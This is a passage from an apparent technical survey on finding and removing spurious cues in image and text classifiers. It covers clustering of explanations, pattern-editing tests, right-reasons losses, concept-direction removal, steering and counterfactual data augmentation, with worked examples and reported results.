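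Overall accuracy would again have hidden the problem. SpRAy labelled about 96 percent of the watermark images correctly, but assigning every image to its class's majority group would have scored 98 percent.

The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy became known for finding a source tag in photographs of horses. But some of those photographs had the tag and others didn't, whereas every portrait had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Delzer and Bender also suspect that ten varied images are too few to form a recognizable cluster.

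Some clusters reflected a different feature from the one the researchers had planted. A few tissue images from one hospital, all in the healthy class, had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the color cast. In the hair-color task, it often grouped portraits by background color instead of gender. These groupings may not be errors, because a black bar can match a class by chance in a small sample, and the classifier may have used it. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they couldn't check. A developer who corrected only the bar would have left the color cast in place.

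The good results also depended on knowledge that a developer might not have. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings and network layers. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same clusters. They also couldn't tell from the heatmaps which settings would work, because clear heatmaps of faces often led to poor clusters while less readable heatmaps of the squares led to good ones.

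### Patterns in text, tested by editing

A developer can check a suspected cue more directly in text, because words are easy to remove. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, filters patterns statistically and then edits them out of texts. For the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, it started with 625 patterns from a language model. Removing duplicates and faulty patterns left 172, and statistical filtering and ranking reduced these to ten.

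The edits confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These included three versions of word overlap, which pushed the classifiers towards "implies". Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that label by 11 to 15 percentage points. Negation in the second sentence pushed them towards "contradicts", and removing it lowered the probability of that label by about 8 points. A second sentence much longer than the first pushed them towards "neither". BERT also relied on three combinations involving words such as "no" and "never" that had no reliable effect on RoBERTa.

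Neither classifier passed the test for the pattern with the strongest correlation. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of "contradicts" were ten times as high. The test used only 27 distinct sentence pairs, so it is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that neither model exploits this correlation. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by about 7 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did, and a larger sample might well have confirmed the effect.

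A person checked 100 of the edits, half from this task and half from a task on toxic comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label. However, an edit always changes something else in the sentence too, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern. UNMASK also can't find cues that can't be written as a line of code, such as a writing style.

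Another mistake is to treat a legitimate cue as spurious. In the toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Most were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points, was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic. A person therefore still has to judge the cues that the edits confirm.

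Ravuru and Srivastava tested five patterns on single sentences from film reviews and eight on full reviews, and the edits confirmed none of them as cues. Removing the patterns changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points on single sentences and 0.7 points on full reviews. The researchers had expected this, because the patterns were lists of words like "awful" and "brilliant", which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. Since the edits had to preserve the review's meaning, the classifier could presumably still find the sentiment in the remaining words.

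Sentiment classifiers may still use spurious cues that were not among the candidates. The candidates included no film titles, actors' names or numerical ratings, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found that reversing ratings changed a third of BERT's predictions on reviews that contained them. The result also comes from a single training run of one model.

### Why a support set is too small for these statistics

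UNMASK's statistics, which drew on 5,000 labelled examples, can't identify even a cue that matches every label in a typical support set.

Suppose there are five examples per class, and a cue appears in all five examples of one class and none of the other. Fisher's exact test, which UNMASK uses, calculates how often chance alone would produce so strong a match. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten examples contain the cue, and two of them separate the classes perfectly. The p-value is therefore

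p = 2 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.008.

For a single cue chosen in advance, this would count as significant. But a developer who searches 1,000 candidate cues should expect about two perfect matches by chance, as calculated earlier. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of candidates, which gives 0.00005. A perfect match's p-value of 0.008 is about 160 times too large. UNMASK uses a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. Under this procedure, these perfect matches would count as significant only if about 159 of the 1,000 cues had one.

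With nine examples per class, a cue that appears in every example of one class and none of the other would pass the Bonferroni limit, with a p-value of 2 ÷ 48,620, or about 0.00004. But few cues are that regular. To pass in the support set of 50 film reviews, a title would have to appear in at least 13 of the 25 positive reviews and none of the negative ones. A title that appears in only one review has a p-value of 1.

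More labelled data wouldn't necessarily help, because the test measures whether a correlation exists in film reviews generally. *Soylent Green* probably has no strong correlation with praise outside this support set, so in a sample of 5,000 reviews, UNMASK's filter might correctly find no correlation and discard the title, even though the few-shot model had learned to rely on it. Statistics on a large dataset can find cues that come from how people collected the data, but they can miss correlations that arise by chance in a particular support set.

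Unlabelled data can fill part of the gap. UNMASK's language model proposes patterns without seeing labels, so a developer can also apply that step to unlabelled reviews. They can then run the few-shot model on thousands of reviews and check which patterns correlate with its predictions. If the model predicts "positive" for 80 percent of the reviews that mention a particular film title but only half of the others, the title is worth investigating as a possible cue, though the film may simply be good.

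A developer can test whether a film title affects the model by editing a few reviews. They insert the title into reviews that don't mention a film, or swap it for another title, and record how the model's probability changes. They don't need the correct labels, as long as the edit doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. If the title had no consistent effect, the probability would be as likely to fall as to rise. The chance that it would move in the same direction in all 16 reviews is 2 × (1/2)^16, or about 0.00003, which is low enough to be significant even after correction for 1,000 candidates. So 16 unlabelled reviews can provide stronger evidence about the title's effect on the model than ten labelled reviews can provide about the cue.

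A consistent effect may still be too small to matter. Ravuru and Srivastava ignored effects below 3 percentage points, which is also sensible for developers training on few examples. The test covers only cues that a person or a language model suggested.

### Does the order of explanations bias the judge?

People who judge many explanations in a row might be swayed by the ones they see first. In earlier research, people who saw a system's errors early trusted it less, and people who saw its successes early relied on it too much. But those participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system.

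In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in a task closer to a correction loop. They showed 713 people blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked what an image classifier had relied on. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

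In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the box was right for 60 percent of them. For one group most of the errors came early, for another they came late, and for a third they were evenly spread. The order barely affected the quality of the corrections. On average, participants' boxes covered 75 or 76 percent of the face in all three groups. The only clear effect was on hard images with a misplaced box, where people who had seen many errors early kept slightly less of the wrong box, with an average overlap of 19 percent compared with 24 percent in the other groups.

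The second experiment had two sessions, with a supposed update to the model between them. The model's accuracy in the first session (40, 60 or 80 percent) didn't affect how much people agreed with it in the second. Their corrections again covered the same share of the face in every group, 78 percent. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness didn't differ between groups in either experiment.

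Developers can still randomize the order, since it takes no extra effort, but the difficulty of the images mattered far more. In the first experiment, participants covered 88 percent of the face in easy images and only 62 percent in hard ones. They also did worse when the model's box was wrong (69 percent) than when it was right (80 percent), so they were less accurate when the model needed correcting. The test was also a favorable one, because participants knew that the right explanation was a face, while someone looking for an unsuspected cue in an X-ray wouldn't know what to look for.

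## How can training stop a model from using a known cue?

A developer who knows the cue can train the model with a penalty for using it. The penalty can apply to marked parts of the input, such as a film title, or to a concept direction inside the network. Both kinds have worked in experiments, but they can damage useful information that overlaps with the cue, and the model may start relying on another cue instead.

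### The right-reasons loss

Ordinary training rewards only correct answers. The classifier that treated *Soylent Green* as praise was right about the review that taught it to do so, so further training on the same 50 reviews gives it no reason to change. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a loss that also takes the model's reasons into account. An annotator marks the input features that shouldn't affect the label, and training then minimizes

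L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (Σ_k log p_nk)]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The three terms are:

- **Right answers.** Here y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability the model gives that class. The term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities.
- **Right reasons.** A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that feature would change the sum of the log-probabilities. Unmarked features add nothing.
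- **Small weights.** This standard term keeps the model's weights θ from growing too large.

The loss penalizes large gradients for irrelevant features but doesn't penalize small ones for relevant features. Ross and colleagues chose this design because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and a small gradient can be appropriate when the model is confident.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. They are usually chosen by accuracy on held-out data, which is unreliable if those data also contain the cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

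### Why the choice of gradient matters

The right-reasons term uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, and this choice has a surprising effect. Take the earlier linear classifier, whose score includes w × x for the marked word. If p is the probability of praise, the gradients of the two log-probabilities are

∂ log p ÷ ∂x = (1 − p)w and ∂ log(1 − p) ÷ ∂x = −pw.

They add up to (1 − 2p)w, so the penalty on the marked word, before multiplying by λ₁, is

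((1 − 2p)w)².

In the earlier review "*Soylent Green* has a dull plot", "Soylent" had a weight of 1.4 and the probability of praise was about 0.646. The penalty is therefore (−0.291 × 1.4)², or about 0.17.

If "dull" had a weight of −1.5 instead of −0.9, the score would be zero, the probability of praise would be 50 percent, and the penalty would be zero. But the model would still be using the title, because deleting "Soylent" would lower that probability to 20 percent.

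Penalties based on other gradients have different gaps. For a weight of 1.4, they come to:

| Gradient in the penalty | p = 0.5 | p = 0.646 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the log-probabilities | 0 | 0.17 | 1.88 |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Log-odds | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

A few-shot model that has fitted its support set well is confident about nearly every example in it. On those examples, the penalties in the second and third rows almost vanish, while the summed version is close to its maximum. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that log-probabilities worked best, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. The log-odds penalty does not shrink on confident examples in this model, because the title changes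 the log-odds by the same amount in every review.

In a linear classifier, the gap at 0.5 does little harm if the annotator has marked the title in several reviews, because the title has the same weight in all of them and the model is unlikely to predict 0.5 for every one. In a neural network, the title's effect can differ from review to review, so a small penalty on the marked reviews doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the title in others.

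### How many marks the loss needs

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on images of handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network trained on labels alone classified 55 percent of the test images correctly. When trained with the loss and with the patch marked in every training image, it did as well as the same network trained on ordinary digits, which reached 96 percent.

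A second test was closer to few-shot size. The network was trained on two thirds of a set of 100 examples, each combining 30 measurements of a tumor with four of a flower. Accuracy was 92 percent with both kinds of measurement but fell to 81 percent when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with those four features marked, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

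Marking every example isn't always necessary. In a set of tiny color images, two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corners matched, and whether three pixels at the top all differed. Without marked images, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5 percent of the training set. If every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

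The marks can also reduce the need for labels. When Ross and colleagues marked every pixel except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100 images to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 with labels alone. Marking only the corners, which forced the network to learn the harder rule, lowered its accuracy on small training sets.

If nobody knows which features to mark, the developer can train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients, train a second model that avoids them, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained without patches, but some later models used the patches again.

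The loss can lower accuracy when the marked regions helped the model on ordinary data. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) found that the loss reduced accuracy from 74.6 percent to between 68.4 and 72.4 percent, depending on the settings.

### Removing a concept direction or penalizing its use

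Marking pixels doesn't help when a cue covers the whole image. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened some hand X-rays from one age group, so a network learned to associate brightness with that age. A mask for this cue has to cover the entire image, including the bones. One network was 49.8 percent accurate on brightened X-rays, and the right-reasons loss didn't change that.

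A concept direction can represent such a cue. P-ClArC, a method that Anders and colleagues introduced, removes the direction from the activations of every input:

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z).

Here a stands for the activations, v is the cue's direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of examples without the cue. The formula measures how far an input lies from that average along v and subtracts the difference.

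In the earlier example of two neurons, the direction for "blue" is (1, 0) when scaled to length 1, and green vases have average activations of (1, 1). A blue vase with activations (5, 2) is 4 units above the green average along this direction, so the formula changes its activations to (1, 2). The later layers then receive the same amount of "blue" as from an average green vase. P-ClArC requires no further training, but the developer has to keep applying the formula when the model is in use. A related method, A-ClArC, adds the cue's direction to the activations during fine-tuning so that the later layers learn to ignore it.

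RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues developed, applies the idea of the right-reasons loss to a concept direction. It fine-tunes the model with the extra term

L_RR = (∇_a[m · f(a)] · v)²,

where f(a) contains the class scores and m says how much each class counts. If the gradient of the "vase" score is (0.5, 2), its sensitivity to "blue" is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the first number to zero, and it can leave the second alone. The developer freezes the layers up to the one where v was measured, since otherwise training could change what the direction represents.

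The choice of gradient matters here too. If "blue" raises the "vase" score by as much as it lowers the "bowl" score, the sum of the scores doesn't change, so giving every class a weight of 1 in m produces no penalty. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by randomly giving each class a weight of 1 or −1 for each example, probably because these opposite effects then don't always cancel out.

The developer can also use m to protect classes for which the feature is relevant. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to photographs of tench, a fish, and the networks they trained came to rely on it. Removing the timestamp's direction for all classes made the networks worse at recognizing objects such as digital clocks, which have similar numerals. When RR-ClArC penalized reliance on the direction only for the tench class, accuracy on those other classes stayed about the same.

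Both methods depend on an accurate direction. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by adding a cue to images and measuring how the activations changed. Directions calculated from the covariance between the activations and the cue had a similarity above 0.9 to the average change, where 1 is a perfect match. Directions from linear classifiers, the more common choice, had a similarity below 0.6, and corrections based on them were less effective. RR-ClArC lengthened training by about 20 percent for one network, compared with about 73 percent for the pixel-based loss.

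### When the direction also carries useful information

P-ClArC assumes that the cue's direction represents only the cue. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible counterexample, a classifier that uses hurdles to recognize horses. The direction for "hurdle" may overlap with the one for "stripes", which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses. Removing the hurdle direction could then make the classifier worse at recognizing zebras.

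They measured this problem on computer-generated pictures of two kinds of bird. Some training pictures of the first kind contained a green box, and the researchers deliberately labelled these as the second kind, so the network learned to predict the second kind whenever it saw the box. As a result, the direction for "green box" partly represented the second kind of bird, and ordinary pictures of that bird activated it strongly. P-ClArC moved many of these pictures into the wrong class, and accuracy on pictures without a box fell from 98.8 to 40.1 percent.

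The same thing happened with real skin photographs, where the cues were bandages, pen marks and light reflections. The direction for "reflection" also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Removing all three cues lowered one network's accuracy from 83.3 to 61.0 percent on photographs without them.

Bareeva and colleagues propose removing the direction only when necessary. The model first makes its usual prediction. Depending on the version, the correction then applies if the model predicts a class linked to the cue, if a detector finds the cue in the image, or only if both are true. When both were required, accuracy on the skin photographs without cues was 83.0 percent, almost the same as before the correction.

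Correcting the network only when both conditions are met can miss images that contain the cue. When the researchers added reflections to every test photograph, a second network was 20.1 percent accurate without correction. Removing the directions every time raised its accuracy to 56.8 percent, but removing them only when both conditions were met raised it to just 27.4 percent. Even when an image does contain the cue, the correction can also remove useful information.

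RR-ClArC has the same problem. In a test on portraits, a network had learned to treat a shirt collar as evidence against blond hair, because many people with collars were dark-haired men in suits. The penalty raised its accuracy on portraits with collars from 58.3 to 77.6 percent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary portraits from 96.6 to 92.0 percent. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the model can no longer use a correlation that holds in those portraits.

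The risk is greatest with a direction calculated by comparing blue vases with green bowls. That direction mixes color with shape, so removing it could destroy the classifier's ability to tell vases from bowls.

### Removing internal features from language models

Developers of language models can let a program find the features a classifier uses and have a person sort them, instead of calculating a direction for a cue they already suspect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SHIFT. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one word. The developer ranks the features by their effect on the classifier, and a person looks at the texts that activate each one. The developer then sets the irrelevant features to zero.

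Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Removing the autoencoder features related to gender raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced test data from about 62 to about 88 percent. Retraining the classifier with those features still removed raised accuracy to about 93 percent. The correction needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses, so it is useful when such counterexamples are missing. But it depends on the autoencoder separating gender from profession, and on a person recognizing which features relate to gender.

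Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). Their method removes directions that represent unwanted concepts from a language model's activations while the model learns a new task. The model can't use those concepts during training, so it has to find another way to fit the examples. After training, the developer runs the model without removing the directions.

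One of the three tasks was the insecure-code problem described earlier, with several thousand training examples. The method reduced harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the coding task. These results don't show how well the method would work with a support set of 50 examples, which would give less evidence about which directions training is strengthening.

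### Letting other models do the marking

The right-reasons loss needs a mask for each marked image, which takes experts a lot of time. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, replace this work with a short description of each class. Their method turns the descriptions into masks as follows:

1. It selects the training images about which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that cues make images easy to classify.
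2. It computes an attribution map for each image and divides the image into regions according to where the positive attribution is concentrated.
3. A large vision-language model receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description of the class. It then discusses whether each region is relevant.
4. A language model converts the discussion into a yes or no for each region.
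5. The irrelevant regions become the mask in the right-reasons loss, and the developer fine-tunes the classifier on a mixture of these and ordinary training images.

Koebler and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays with an added letter that served as a hospital tag. The training set contained 1,000 images, and the tag appeared on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5 percent of the arthritic ones. The method generated masks for 256 images. Over seven runs, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points, and overall accuracy didn't fall. Worst-group accuracy also improved on a larger set of skin photographs, where the cue was colored bandages.

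The first step saved a good deal of work. Fifty-six percent of the images it selected contained the tag, compared with 25 percent of randomly chosen images and 2 percent of the images the classifier was least confident about.

The quality of the vision-language model also matters. With GPT-4o, 87 percent of the regions marked as irrelevant contained part of the tag. With the newer GPT-5, 100 percent did, and the gain in worst-group accuracy rose to 20 points. The small GPT-4o-mini got only 42 percent of these judgments right, yet worst-group accuracy still improved by 9 points. Current models would probably make few mistakes on a cue as plain as a letter at the edge of an X-ray.

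Subtler cues remain difficult. The method divides the image into areas, so it can't separate a color cast from the tissue beneath it. An expert may also recognize a disease from experience without being able to describe what to look for.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) automates the descriptions as well. It works mainly with vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. A language model lists visible features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. Fine-tuning then raises the attribution inside these regions and lowers it everywhere else. A further term rewards the network for staying with its own predictions, which keeps it from losing accuracy as its attribution shifts to these regions.

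The fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The following table gives the average change in accuracy for four pretrained networks, in percentage points:

| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Photographs chosen because earlier models failed on them (ImageNet-A) | +7.3 | +8.0 |
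| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| Art, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Sketches | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The gains on the other 500 classes are the most interesting result, because the networks can't have achieved them by memorizing features of particular classes. They seem to have learned to rely less on backgrounds in general. However, these networks had already learned all 1,000 classes from over a million images. Elisha and colleagues also used 30 images per class to check the lists of features, so the whole procedure used more than the 1,500 images. Skipping this check gave worse results.

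Automatically generated lists can also include a spurious cue as an acceptable feature. Elisha and colleagues say that water can legitimately help a network recognize a duck. In the waterbird task, listing water would strengthen the cue that the developer wants to remove. A developer who knows the cue should therefore read the lists before fine-tuning, which is easy because a typical few-shot task has few classes.

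### Does penalizing wrong reasons teach the right ones?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that it is better to show a model the right reason than to list wrong ones, because a model trained not to use a film's title could still learn to use the director's name. They also see two technical problems with the right-reasons loss. Attributions can misrepresent what a model relies on, and the gradients for right answers and right reasons may point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the model learns slowly or settles on a poor solution.

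One method requires a rationale for each image, such as a box around a bird's beak. It adds a layer between the network's feature extractor and its classifier, and training alternates between two stages. In one, the whole network learns from the labels. In the other, the network processes both the full image and a copy that shows only the rationale, and training adjusts the added layer until the features of the full image resemble those of the copy. This stage changes only the added layer, so it doesn't directly interfere with training the other weights on the labels.

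One of their tasks was to decide whether a triangle points up or down. To check whether networks had learned this rule and not some other property of the pictures, Tao and Shokri also tested them on pentagons cut from the triangles. Average accuracy on the pentagons over 30 networks was:

| Training images | Labels only | Right-reasons loss | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.1% | 56.5% | 71.0% |
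| 50 | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

On another task with 50 training images, pairs of networks trained with the two-stage method agreed on 93 percent of test images, compared with 56 percent for pairs trained on labels alone. When the researchers added colored or plain squares whose position or color revealed the class, the two-stage method again had the highest accuracy on images without the squares.

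These are some of the few results from truly few-shot training sets, but most come from simple drawings and very small networks, and the only real photographs showed two species of bird. Tao and Shokri also tried several learning rates for their own method but did not tune it extensively, and a different setup might have helped the right-reasons loss. In Ross and colleagues' color images, penalizing everything except the right pixels reduced the number of training images needed about a hundredfold, so a penalty can evidently teach a model the right reason if the marks rule out all others.

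Elisha and colleagues' results also count against a general rule. Their loss encourages the right regions and penalizes the rest, and they tested each part separately on one network. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the full method raised accuracy from 16.1 to 24.1 percent. It still reached 24.1 percent without the encouragement, but only 19.1 without the penalty. On art and cartoons, the encouragement mattered more. When backgrounds are the main problem, penalizing them may be enough, at least for a pretrained network that has already learned what the objects look like. A network that learns from ten images lacks that earlier training, so Tao and Shokri's argument is stronger in that case.

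Tao and Shokri's method adds to the cost of each explained image, which needs a box as well as a label. At the prices they cite, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box 3.6 cents, so an explained image has to replace four labelled ones to break even. They report that their method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten. In medicine and other fields where examples are scarce, the boxes may be worthwhile even when they cost more.

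### Steering without changing the weights

A developer who can't retrain a model can try to correct its predictions while it runs. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) do this for language models that read hospital records and answer whether a patient has a certain disease. Llama 3.1 8B, their main model, often gave a different answer when they changed only the patient's stated gender, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. For hypertension, this happened with 53.5 percent of the records.

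Their method doesn't need to know the cue. It reads the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at an early layer and at the last one, and then does one of three things:

- If both layers prefer the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, it pushes the model towards that answer.
- If both prefer "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes the model towards "no".
- In all other cases, it leaves the prediction alone.

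The push changes the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" from m to m + 2αe, where α sets the strength of the push and e is the early preference, whose sign sets the direction. With α = 0.5 and an early preference for "yes" of 1.2 that later grows to 2.5, the push adds 1.2 to the difference. Contextual calibration also adjusts the answer scores, but it makes the same adjustment for every input.

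Across 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7 percent of the model's errors and made 1.3 percent of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7 percent of the errors but made 47.5 percent of the correct answers wrong. Choosing when to intervene was essential, because when Sakib and colleagues applied a correction to every record, the share of correct "yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1 to 6.4 percent.

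The method also reduced the influence of gender but did not eliminate it. The share of predictions that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent overall and from 53.5 to 38.0 percent for hypertension. For two of the 16 diseases, high triglycerides and venous insufficiency, the share rose by more than 3 percentage points. The method fixed 19.8 percent of the errors that depended on the stated gender, compared with 4.9 percent of those that occurred with either gender.

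Steering suits a developer who has a prompted model and no counterexamples, but it requires access to the model's internal layers and an extra pass through the model for every record. The developer also needs some labelled records to choose how strongly to steer. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the benefit for larger models is unclear. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's reliance on gender returns in full when the developer turns steering off.

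## How can new or reweighted examples break the cue?

A developer can break a cue by adding training examples in which the cue and the label don't go together, or by giving more weight to any such examples already in the data. Reweighting takes less work, but it needs at least a few examples of every combination of cue and label. New examples can supply a missing combination if someone labels them correctly.

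### CAIPI adds altered copies with the same label

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced CAIPI, a method that turns a person's corrections into training examples:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, typically one about which the classifier is uncertain, and shows a person the prediction and an explanation of it.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part.
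3. For each marked part, the program makes a fixed number of copies of the example and changes only that part, for instance by filling it with random values. The copies keep the label.
4. The program adds the example and its copies to the training data, retrains the classifier and starts again.

The copies of the *Soylent Green* review with other titles, which Lu and colleagues used, follow the same principle.

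A small case shows why this can work. Suppose a linear classifier has to tell horses from cars, and its score is

score = h × (1 if a horse is visible) + t × (1 if a source tag is present) + b,

where a positive score means "horse". The training data contain one horse with a tag and one car without. Training looks for the smallest weights (in terms of h² + t²) that give horses a score of at least 1 and cars a score of at most −1. The solution is h = 1, t = 1 and b = −1, so the classifier relies on the tag as much as on the horse.

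Now a person marks the tag, and the program adds a copy of the horse photograph without it, still labelled "horse". The horse alone must now produce a score of 1, and the solution changes to h = 2, t = 0 and b = −1:

| Photograph | Score before the copy | Score after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 1 | 1 |
| Car without tag | −1 | −1 |
| Horse without tag | 0 | 1 |
| Car with tag | 0 | −1 |

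One copy is enough here, but not for every classifier. In logistic regression, any increase in confidence in the correct label lowers the loss slightly. Since the tag still appears only with horses, it would keep some positive weight. The developer can prevent this by also pasting the tag onto photographs of cars.

Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on 70,000 pictures of fashion products in ten classes. As in Ross and colleagues' test with digits, each picture had a corner patch whose shade revealed the class only in the training data. A simple neural network was 48 percent accurate without corrections and 82 percent with one altered copy of each training picture. With more copies, it passed the 85 percent achieved with the right-reasons loss. More copies probably help because they reduce the share of training pictures with the telltale shade, from half with one copy per picture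 to a sixth with five.

These corrections came from a program that always marked the patch correctly. Teso and Kersting also found that the copies had little effect on a type of linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but a clear effect on a type that favors a few and could therefore represent the intended rule on its own.

In a separate questionnaire, 17 students watched a classifier learn a simple rule they already knew. When they saw only its predictions, 35 percent believed it had learned the rule. This rose to 65 percent when explanations showed that it had, and fell to 12 percent when explanations showed that it hadn't. People can therefore use explanations to spot a wrong reason when they know the right one, as step 2 of CAIPI requires.

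CAIPI doesn't need the model's gradients, so it works with any classifier. A developer could also add altered copies of examples to a prompt, though long ones would soon fill it.

### CAIPI and the right-reasons loss in gender classification

Satriani and colleagues compared CAIPI with the right-reasons loss on 1,830 photographs of one person each, half labelled male and half female. The networks tended to use the background, so the researchers made copies of the photographs and altered everything outside the person's outline, for example by inverting or shifting the colors. They corrected five photographs at a time, making one, three or five altered copies of each. They used outlines from the dataset in place of marks from a human annotator.

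The loss always lowered accuracy, but CAIPI's effect depended on the settings. With CAIPI, accuracy ranged from 64.4 to 75.4 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for the original network. At best, CAIPI classified about two more photographs correctly in a test set of 257, which could easily be chance, especially since the researchers tried 22 settings in all.

CAIPI moved more of the network's attributions onto the person than the loss did. On a scale where 1 means the highlighted area matches the person's outline exactly, the original network scored 0.32. The loss raised this to at most 0.36 and CAIPI to as much as 0.50, but the network that scored 0.50 was only 66.1 percent accurate. Combining the two methods gave a better balance between attribution and accuracy. In one version, the background's share of the attribution fell from 74 to 51 percent, while accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

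The effect on fairness was small. Women accounted for 53.8 percent of the original network's errors, and in most settings this share moved by less than two points, sometimes in the wrong direction. Satriani and colleagues cite a version of CAIPI that reduced it to 52.0 percent as an example of a fairer result, but this version made many more errors on both women and men. Per 1,000 photographs, the original network misclassified about 137 women and 117 men, and the corrected one misclassified about 176 women and 163 men.

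The outlines also included clothing, which is therefore the same in every copy, so altering the background can't teach a network to ignore a stereotypical piece of clothing.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation step by step

CAIPI works only if a person can mark the cue, which is difficult when it is a color or a size. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, avoid marking with a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD):

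1. For each training image, a program uses a generative model to find a small change that makes the classifier predict a different class.
2. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the original with the changed image and judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If the true class hasn't changed, the program adds the changed image to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process with new counterfactuals.

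If an image's true class has changed, the classifier responded to a relevant feature, so there is nothing to correct. Bender and colleagues' algorithm leaves such images out, although they also describe adding them with the new label.

In the watermarked portraits, the watermark is usually bolder when the person smiles. If a classifier relies on the watermark, the smallest change that flips its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" may be a bolder watermark. The teacher sees that the mouth is the same, so the altered portrait enters the training data as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark.

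This is why CFKD can work when a minority group is empty. Suppose the training data consist of 25 smiling faces with bold watermarks and 25 unsmiling faces with faint ones. If every counterfactual changes only the watermark, one round adds 25 smiling faces with faint watermarks and 25 unsmiling faces with bold ones. All four groups now have 25 members, and the watermark no longer predicts the class. The search for a small change finds the watermark, so nobody has to know about it in advance.

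The generative model must be able to draw a bold watermark on an unsmiling face, but it can learn what bold watermarks look like from the smiling portraits. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD remained effective on these portraits and on simple pictures of squares even when the minority groups had no examples.

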